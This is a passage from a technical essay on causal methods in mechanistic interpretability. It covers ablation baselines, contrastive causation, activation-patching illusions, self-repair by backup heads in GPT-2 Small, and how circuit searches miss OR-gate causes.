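Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues found better evidence in variants of the task, where they used ROME and other editing methods to erase a fact, strengthen it, or make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. In these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing scores on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

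They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Layers add to a running sum, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. On this view, tracing tests which states carried the fact in a particular run, while editing tests where a change would produce a different answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm a claim about what caused the original answer, although Hase and colleagues list many studies that used edits in this way. Their result doesn't refute the tracing either, and they still consider it informative about where a model carries facts.

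### Rather than what?

Some philosophers hold that "C caused E" is incomplete without alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes three versions. One adds an alternative to the effect, one adds an alternative to the cause, and the third, which Jonathan Schaffer defended in 2005, adds both. Weber and De Bal quote Schaffer's wording: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". For example, the mention of the Eiffel Tower rather than the Colosseum caused a model to answer "Paris" rather than "Rome", but the mention of the Eiffel Tower rather than the Louvre did not, because the model would have answered "Paris" either way. Weber and De Bal note that in law the contrast is with lawful conduct.

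Not everyone accepts that causation itself has four terms. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualisms* (2013) contrasts an older view, held by Lewis among others, on which context affects only which causal statements are appropriate to make, with a newer one on which it affects which of them are true. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this, because the contrast is already part of the measurement. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component z on a prompt x as

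IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is the output measure, z₁ is the actual activation, and "do" marks an intervention that sets z to z₂. The effect has no value until someone chooses z₂, which is Schaffer's C*.

Suppose a head's activation is 3 on the original prompt, −1 on a contrasting prompt with the opposite answer, and 1 on average. The logit difference is the activation minus 0.5, and the model gives the original answer if this difference is positive. For the last two rows of the table, suppose also that the data contain only these two kinds of prompt, in equal numbers.

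| Replacement | What C* is | Activation | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 2.5 | original |
| Zero | no output from the head | 0 | −0.5 | flips |
| Mean | the head's average output | 1 | 0.5 | unchanged |
| Counterfactual (patching) | its output on the contrasting prompt | −1 | −1.5 | flips |
| Resampled | its output on a randomly drawn prompt | 3 or −1 | 2.5 or −1.5 | flips in half of draws |
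| Optimised | the constant that harms predictions least | 0.5 | 0 | tie |

Optimised replacement, or optimal ablation, uses the constant that minimises the model's loss over a dataset. In the example, the loss at a logit difference of d is log(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>) on prompts of the first kind and log(1 + e<sup>d</sup>) on the others. The sum is lowest at d = 0, which corresponds to an activation of 0.5.

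The head, the prompt and the network are the same in every row, but under the but-for test the head is a cause of the answer with zero ablation and patching, and not with mean ablation. These verdicts are consistent because they compare the original activation with different replacements. The original answer won because the activation was 3 rather than 0, but not because it was 3 rather than 1. The claim "the head caused the answer" is unsettled because it doesn't specify the replacement. Halpern's definition would count the head as a cause, since it requires only one permitted alternative that changes the outcome. But activations can in principle take any value, and a large enough one could flip the answer through almost any head, so the definition would count too many heads as causes unless we restrict the alternatives.

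Resampling raises a further difficulty because C* is then a class of values. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives would have made the difference. The example is not uniform, since half of them would. Averaging over many draws gives a logit difference of 0.5, the same as mean ablation, and hides how the effect varies between draws.

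Mueller and colleagues compare replacement activations by which components each one identifies. To find the components that handle grammatical number, an experimenter can run a model on "The key" and "The keys" and replace activations from one prompt with those from the other. This identifies mainly components that are sensitive to number, but it misses components that the task needs on both prompts. Zero and mean ablation identify both kinds, but also irrelevant components. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after that word, although the neuron has no general role in grammar. Mueller and colleagues consider zero the least principled choice, because a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero.

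### How much the choice matters in practice

Li and Subramani (2026) report some reassuring evidence in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five language models of up to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. A task's circuit was the set of components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They removed each circuit by setting its activations to zero, then repeated the experiment using each component's average activation over altered versions of the prompts instead of zero.

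Zero and mean ablation gave very similar results. When they removed one task's circuit and tested the model on another task, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across task pairs. For circuits made up of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they ranked the neurons. They also measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they removed a circuit than when they removed a random set of the same size, as a share of its normal accuracy. With one ranking method, this extra loss averaged 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. The largest differences were in neuron circuits from the two Llama models. In one of them, the figure fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

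The choice of ranking method mattered more. Two standard methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of those methods produced for two different tasks shared 56%.

This supports using either replacement for claims about which large groups of components a task generally needs. It doesn't remove the problem in the worked example, which concerns one head and one answer. Removing a tenth of a model's components may wreck its performance whatever replaces them, and average losses can correlate highly even if the two replacements lead to different conclusions on many single prompts. Li and Subramani also compared only zero with the mean, not resampled, counterfactual or optimised values.

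### The baseline in integrated gradients

Researchers who attribute an output to parts of the input face the same choice. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the actual input x with a baseline x′ that is supposed to represent an absence of information. If F is the output measure, the score of input feature i is

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

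As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average slope of the output along this line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved. The scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they explain the difference between two outputs, not F(x) alone.

If we treat the head's activation in the worked example as the only input, the slope is always 1 and the score is 3 minus the baseline. The score is therefore 3 for a baseline of zero, 2 for the mean and 4 for the contrasting prompt. The answer flips only when the score exceeds the original lead of 2.5, so the verdicts match those in the table. A feature that equals its baseline always scores zero, so with an all-black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a photographed crow get no credit for the label "crow". For text, a common baseline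 is a vector of zeros, which may not correspond to any word.

Li and Subramani used a version of the method that scores a model's internal components, with a contrasting prompt as the baseline. It multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the average slope at five points on the line between the prompts' embeddings. Averaging helps when the slope at the actual activation is near zero, because an estimate from that slope alone would be small even if the component mattered a lot. A contrasting prompt is also easier to interpret than a vector of zeros. But the points between the two prompts are numerical blends that no text would produce.

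### States that the network never enters

Many replacements are values that the component never outputs in normal use. In the worked example, the head outputs either 3 or −1, so its average of 1 never occurs. Later layers were not trained on such values, so their response may reveal more about how they handle unfamiliar inputs than about how they produced the original answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a striking case. They studied patches that change an activation only along one direction, meaning one particular weighted combination of its numbers, because a single direction often seems to represent a feature. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

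h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The input affects the output only through the third unit.

Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in the value for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Changing the input from 1 to 5 would change the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5), and the part of this change along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched units are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change h₃, the only unit that contributes to the output in the original runs. The difference in h₁ activated h₂, which was zero in both of those runs.

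The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention Mary and John going to a shop and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model partly relies on the order of the names to find it. Makelov and colleagues searched the perceptron in layer 8 for a direction whose patching would make the model act as if the order were reversed. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7% of the right answer's lead, but patching the whole perceptron, which contains that direction, increased the lead by 8%. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the perceptron's output, the patch removed only 13.5% of the lead. The same check made little difference in the residual stream, where earlier work suggested that the model does carry this information. The patch there removed 140.7% of the lead before the check and 127.5% after.

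They also connect this to Hase and colleagues' finding. A ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it could also work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. Their best argument is that the check also rejects the right answer in the three-unit network. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of h₃ alone has a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, and the working unit looks like an illusion too. They also regard the patch in GPT-2's perceptron as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure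 by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that removes half the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot settle the matter alone. They propose studying the variation that real inputs produce, and they hold that patching does this by construction. That is true of patching a whole layer, but not of patching a single direction. In the three-unit network, real inputs always make h₁ and h₃ equal, so patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. But h₃ does take the value 5 on some input, whereas h₂ never takes the value 2.

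A contrastive account of causation still allows the dormant unit to count as a cause. In this network, h₂ being 0 rather than 2 did cause the output to be 1 rather than 5. Philosophers face the same problem with omissions. If the Queen had watered a stranger's plants, they would have lived, but few people would say that her failure to do so killed them. The contrastive form makes a causal claim precise, but whether the claim is worth asserting depends on a further judgement about which alternatives are relevant, and perhaps about what is normal.

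### Choosing a replacement

Resampling is the most direct way to avoid unnatural values, because each replacement is a value the component takes on some prompt. But the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt, so the combination of activations may be one that no prompt produces. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Since a constant carries no information about the prompt, the loss that remains is the minimum that removing this information could cause. This makes optimal ablation useful for measuring how much a task depends on a component. It is less suitable for explaining a single answer, because the constant depends on the whole dataset and the component might never produce it.

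Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, suggest a control that works with any replacement. In image classification networks, they replaced the output of one block at a time with its average. For comparison, they made a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its numbers so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed. If the shuffled change does as much damage, the ablation measures how fragile that position is, not what the block contributed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two kinds of damage differed on average by less than 0.05 percentage points of accuracy over 50,000 images. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the control can detect a contribution when there is one. Part of the contrast between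 the networks arises because removing a MambaVision block does little damage anyway. They applied this control only to image models, but nothing in it is specific to images.

The correct default depends on the claim being tested, so none of these remedies identifies it. To test the claim that a head made GPT-2 answer "Mary" rather than "John" because of the order of the names, a researcher should patch in the head's activation from the same sentence with the names swapped. To test whether the model could perform the task without the head, they should use a resampled or optimised value. Zero is appropriate for predicting what would happen if engineers deleted the head, since deletion sets its output to zero. Training data raises the same issue, because the alternative to a document might be a different document or none at all.

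A researcher can also test a range of values instead of one and report where the answer changes. In the worked example, the activation of 3 rather than *any* value below 0.5 caused the original answer to win. That claim meets Northcott's condition and lets readers apply whichever default they prefer. It is harder to make such a claim about a real head, whose output at each token is a list of numbers (64 of them in GPT-2 Small). The researcher can move the whole list gradually towards a chosen alternative and record where the answer flips, but with a different alternative it may flip at a different point or not at all.

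## Backup heads in GPT-2

When an experimenter replaces one activation, every later component computes its output from the altered state, and these outputs sometimes make up for much of what the replacement removed. Researchers first found this effect, called self-repair, in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk.

### The name movers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains gives the right answer. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability was 49%, so another word may come first on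 some prompts. The outcome to explain here is only that "Mary" scores above "John".

Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Early heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Three heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the prompt. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two others, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

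"Interpretability in the Wild" checked for missed name movers by replacing the outputs of all three known ones with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now had much more influence on the answer. The paper calls the eight with the largest influence "backup name movers". Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, and 9.7 and 11.2 attend mainly to "John", the repeated name.

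Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the test with zeros as the replacement. The logit difference fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the two smaller drops. With all eleven removed, the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts.

They also measured how much each group of heads added directly to Mary's lead over John:

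| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| *Logit difference of the whole model* | *2.57* | *2.29* |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the full logit difference because other parts of the model also contribute. The eight backup heads provide only about half of the compensation for the name movers, though the usual summary credits them with all of it. Their contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17.

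### A preemption model

The case looks like preemption, in which the name movers produce "Mary" and keep the backups from doing so. In the simplest causal model, N is 1 if the name movers produce "Mary", B is 1 if the backups do, and M is 1 if GPT-2 predicts "Mary". The equations are B = ¬N and M = N ∨ B. In the actual run, N is 1, B is 0 and M is 1.

The switch and the trainee assassin examples have the same structure as this case, so the same verdicts apply. The name movers fail the but-for test but satisfy Halpern's 2015 definition when B is held at 0. Lee and Bareinboim's definition excludes them, as it excludes the switch. The backups are not a cause under any of these three criteria.

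These verdicts change if we add a variable R for whether the backups can read "Mary" from the prompt:

| Variables besides M | Equations | Causes under Halpern, 2015 | Causes under Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, B | B = not N; M = N or B | name movers | neither |
| N, R | M = N or R | both, jointly | both, separately |
| N, R, B | B = R and not N; M = N or B | name movers | name movers |

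All three models give the same result when the name movers are removed. The model with both R and B is the easiest to defend because it includes both the backups' input and their output, and an experimenter can set either one in the real network. R also corresponds to something in the intact network, where Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups already attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.19, against 0.03 for other heads.

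But the equation for B can't be right for all eight backup heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 can't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. It can only change how later parts of the model respond to those outputs. At least two of the documented backups were therefore not being suppressed by the name movers.

### Direct effects as contingency tests

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, a form of noising. They replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three random names, and froze every other head at its value on the original prompt. The resulting change in the logit difference is that head's direct effect.

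Path patching is nearly the test in Halpern's second condition. The contingency set contains all the other heads, held at their actual values, and the alternative value x′ is the head's output for the random names. Path patching differs mainly in measuring how far the score moves, on average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, instead of whether one answer changes. Ordinary ablation is a but-for test because it leaves the contingency set empty. It therefore measures the total effect, including the responses of later components.

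Gong and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of Halpern's test. If every other contribution stays at its intact value, removing the name movers' 2.52 from a lead of 2.57 leaves 0.05, which is almost a tie. The name movers would then be a cause of "Mary" on some prompts and not on others, and the averages can't show which. (Leaving some heads free might reveal the dependence on more prompts.)

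Freezing only the documented backups isn't enough. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, so "Mary" still scored well above the other name on average. The simple preemption model predicts that it would score lower. The contingency set has to include other heads, and the negative name movers are obvious candidates.

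The verdict also depends on whether we treat the three name movers as one variable or three. They contribute 0.84 each on average, so removing only one, with everything else frozen, would leave a lead of about 1.7. On a typical prompt, then, each head is at most part of a joint cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is itself a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, so those versions would count each head as a cause wherever the heads are jointly a cause under the 2015 definition.

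### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups were a product of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that backups can form without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. On prompts about facts, they ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the original answer. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that the compensation was only partial.

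They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when an earlier attention layer is removed. In most layers and on most prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This was surprising because removing a layer should also damage the later layers that depend on it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on the correct token's score and the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In the terms used here, it is the difference between the results of a contingency test and a but-for test. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families when they ablated individual heads on ordinary text, but it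 was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, and the score sometimes rose after the ablation.

They identified two mechanisms of self-repair that don't require a backup head. The first is normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing the final scores. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. By their rough estimate, this may explain about 30% of self-repair. The second is anti-erasure. If one component adds x to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

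Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. They also asked whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The head matters if we hold the later components at their actual values, but makes no difference if we let them respond.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from the view that backups are dormant until something fails. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), takes a set of primary heads from the experimenter and gives every other head u the score

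score(u) = effect of removing u after the primary heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

The "effect" is the variance of the changes in all token scores, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over prompts. A dormant backup should have a small effect in the intact model and a large one after the primary heads are removed. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores about zero.

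They also prove that some backups can't be found by testing heads one at a time in the intact model. In their construction, the strength of the right answer is

N + (1 − N) × a

where N is 1 while the primary heads work and a is the backup's activation, which is also 1. An irrelevant head has the same activation but doesn't appear in the formula. While N is 1, removing either head changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to either activation is zero. Any score based only on a head's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect must therefore rate the two equally. Setting N to 0 separates them, because the answer then depends entirely on a.

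Given the three name movers in GPT-2 Small, CoAx ranked the other 141 heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best attribution method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When the name movers were replaced with 16 wrong sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage caused by removing them, average recovery was only about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is disturbed. However, CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups.

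Real backup heads are less hidden than the perfectly dormant one in the proof. Without ablation, ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to "Mary" reached 0.96. These results are consistent with the proof, because the first ranking compares heads with each other and the second uses knowledge of the task.

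Circularity is also a risk because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model, and CoAx scored 0.983 on it.

A high score doesn't show that a head repairs the answer, because less than 1% of the measured effect of every documented backup lay in the logit difference between the two names. Freezing heads gives better evidence. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. When they froze the normalisation in a separate test, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation explains only a small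 part of it.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models of up to 8 billion weights on repeated sequences of random tokens. Models continue these sequences with the help of induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. After the four strongest induction heads were removed, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten at random. But ordinary single ablation chose more damaging heads than CoAx in three of the eight models, and the best attribution method did slightly better than CoAx on average. The results show that CoAx finds heads that matter after the removal, but not that these heads were dormant before it or that simpler methods would have missed them.

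### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components were already responding to the main signal before the ablation, mostly by opposing it, and that ablation lifts this opposition rather than switching anything on.

An ordinary ablation gives only one point, which can't show whether a response is sudden or gradual. Ahmad and colleagues therefore place every replacement on a scale. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. A replacement value v has the dose

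λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's activation −1. For the head in the earlier example, with activations of 3 and −1, mean ablation has a dose of 0, zero ablation −0.5 and patching −1. The methods gave different results for that head because they applied different doses. The dose can also vary between prompts. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced head 9.6 with its average, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

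They then measured how much a later unit contributes to the right answer while the main components, which they call the core, are held at a given dose. Between −1 and 1, they report, the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

If the slope γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, whose support for the right answer grows as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes the signal on.

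In their main experiments, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the total effect. Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the right answer's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the dose fell. The researchers chose the 81 units for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the sample is not representative.

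The figure of 68 comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, not of whether the response is straight. To check the shape, they fitted lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the response at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error. As they acknowledge in their appendix, this shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight, but doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth shapes.

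They also tested GPT-2 Small on the name task, using 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers, where this intervention can reach them, and seven of the ten followed the law. All seven were counterweights, but only four of them are among Wang and colleagues' eight backups:

| Heads | Role in Wang and colleagues' circuit | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | backup | −0.084, −0.018, −0.127, −0.018 | follow the law |
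| 10.1, 10.6 | backup | −0.004, −0.012 | no reliable slope |
| 9.0, 9.7 | backup | – | out of reach |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | follows the law |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | curved response |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | follows the law |
| 11.6 | not one of the eight backups | −0.058 | follows the law |

Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup, although it isn't on the original list. Head 10.0 counts as a counterweight only because they left it out of the core. Of the four backups that behave most like ordinary name movers, only 10.10 follows the law, and its slope is small. Gong and colleagues use head 10.6, which has no reliable slope, as their example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. These results don't directly conflict, since one team removed three heads and the other altered two.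 Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten heads pass under a different reference convention, so the flat result for 10.1 and 10.6 is uncertain.

Their account is most convincing for head 10.7, whose slope is seven times the next largest. Earlier work they cite found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the head has less to suppress. This would also help explain why so much of the compensation in Gong and colleagues' figures comes from outside the eight backups.

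### Which heads caused the answer

If the backup heads switch on only when the name movers are ablated, they did little to produce "Mary" in the original run. In that case, the name movers caused the answer, and ablation understates their role because it starts a process that did not occur in the original run.

If the later heads were already acting as counterweights before the ablation, the ablation doesn't trigger any new behaviour. In that case, the name movers raised Mary's score, other heads lowered it in proportion, and removing the name movers removed both effects. The name movers' total effect of 0.28 is then an accurate measure of their net contribution. Head 10.7 was active in the original run, but "Mary" won despite it. The documented backups, by contrast, added 0.57 to Mary's lead as a group in the intact model, and would have added more if the name movers had written less. A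 negative slope therefore doesn't mean that a head favours "John".

Halpern's definition gives the same result for the name movers whether the other heads' contribution changes suddenly or steadily when the name movers are removed. The definition compares two settings, and Gong and colleagues' figures put the other heads' total contribution at −0.21 with the name movers present and +2.07 without them. Both kinds of change are consistent with these values. With the other heads held at −0.21, removing the name movers produces the same near-tie in both cases.

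To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to change the name movers' output in small steps. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level and then rise sharply, whereas a counterweight should change by about the same amount at each step. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, and the average size of the backups' output grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its normal level. They describe this as graded recruitment, but a counterweight would produce such even steps. However, these are averages, which would rise just as smoothly if each backup switched on at a different point on each prompt, so the experimenter has to follow one head on one prompt at a time.

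Strengthening the name movers would be more informative, because a counterweight should then oppose them more strongly, while a backup that is already off can't respond. Neither team tried this. Gong and colleagues only weakened the name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues used doses from 1 down to −7. The closest result is from Rushing and Nanda, who added a GPT-2 Medium head's own output back into its input. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added, as it would for a counterweight.

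The kind of weakening also matters. Ahmad and colleagues' dose gradually exchanges "Mary" for "John", so the name movers are always writing some name. A backup that responds only when no name has been written would look flat at every dose, which might be why 10.1 and 10.6 do. Rushing and Nanda suggest a similar mechanism, in which the name movers clear a signal that a name is still needed and later heads act only if the signal remains. This can't explain all the backups, because Wang and colleagues' averages also preserve the general information that a head is writing a name, and the logit difference still fell by only 5%. But some backups might work this way, so the flat results can't rule out dormant ones. Ruling them out would require scaling all three name movers down to zero in small steps and observing 10.1 and 10.6 on individual prompts.

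## Why circuits leave out causes

A head can look dispensable because other heads compensate when it is removed, or because another head was already having the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Aaron Mueller, 2024) gives the second case as one of two reasons why published circuits probably lack some causes. The other is that the answer may depend on one component, and that component on an earlier one, without the answer depending on the earlier one. A search that keeps only components that change the output will then leave out the earlier one.

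Mueller illustrates overdetermination with two neurons that both excite a third, B, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings B's activation close to the level that produces the behaviour, so removing one barely lowers it, and a search that tests neurons one at a time rejects both. The two neurons needn't have the same function. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and on some texts both would help B predict the name of a country.

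### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Hang Chen, Xinyu Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The paper builds each gate in a toy one-layer transformer with two heads, A1 and A2. For the AND and OR gates, both heads output 1. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For the ADDER gate, A1 outputs 1, A2 outputs 1.5, and the gate outputs their sum.

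| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| removed | normal | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| normal | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and alters one head at a time, which leads to one of the middle rows. The AND gate falls from 1 to 0 in both of these rows, so noising finds both of its heads. The OR gate stays at 1, so noising finds neither of its heads. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one head at a time, which leads to the same middle rows. The AND gate is still at 0 there, but the OR gate has risen to 1, so denoising finds both heads of the OR gate and neither head of the AND gate. The ADDER gate changes under both methods, so both find its heads.

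The two fires form an OR gate, as do the two heads that produced "Paris" in the toy transformer, so noising misses them just as the but-for test does. Denoising finds them, but it can miss components that pass the but-for test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a series of AND-like steps, noising finds every component while denoising finds only the last.

### How a faithful circuit loses a cause

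A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when the experimenter replaces everything outside it. It is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. Researchers usually look for the smallest faithful circuit. For an OR gate, that circuit contains only one of the two heads, because adding the second wouldn't improve the output. This circuit isn't complete, because the other head still produces the output when the first is removed. Hang Chen and colleagues show that, in general, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

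Which head a circuit includes can depend on arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, a widely used program, removes connections in turn and discards each one whose removal makes little difference. On the toy OR gate, it removes A1, finds no change and discards it. Removing A2 then turns the gate off, so ACDC keeps A2. In the opposite order, it would keep A1. EdgePruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, selects one head or the other depending on its random starting values. EAP, which estimates effects from slopes, finds neither head, because the OR gate's output is flat while both are active. A reader of the ACDC circuit might conclude that A2 caused the output and A1 did not, although their roles are identical.

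The proposed remedy is to run each search with both noising and denoising and combine the results. Connections that only noising finds are labelled AND, those that only denoising finds are labelled OR, and those that both find are labelled ADDER. This works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will label them AND.

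Hang Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 Small with three tasks: the name task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and following "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuit was more complete. It also varied less between random seeds. With EdgePruning on the name task, for instance, combined circuits of 1,000 connections differed from one another by about 90 fewer connections on average than noising circuits did. With ACDC and EdgePruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, as expected if noising alone had already found one connection from each OR gate.

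The measured share of each gate type depended heavily on the search method. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning returned far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also returned few AND connections, probably because it judges connections separately. If an AND gate with two inputs contributes 0.8 to the output, each connection gets credit for only 0.4. We therefore can't infer from these shares how common each gate is in GPT-2. The effects of replacing gates were more consistent. On all three tasks, replacing ADDER gates changed the model's token probabilities much more than replacing AND or OR gates, which had similar effects.

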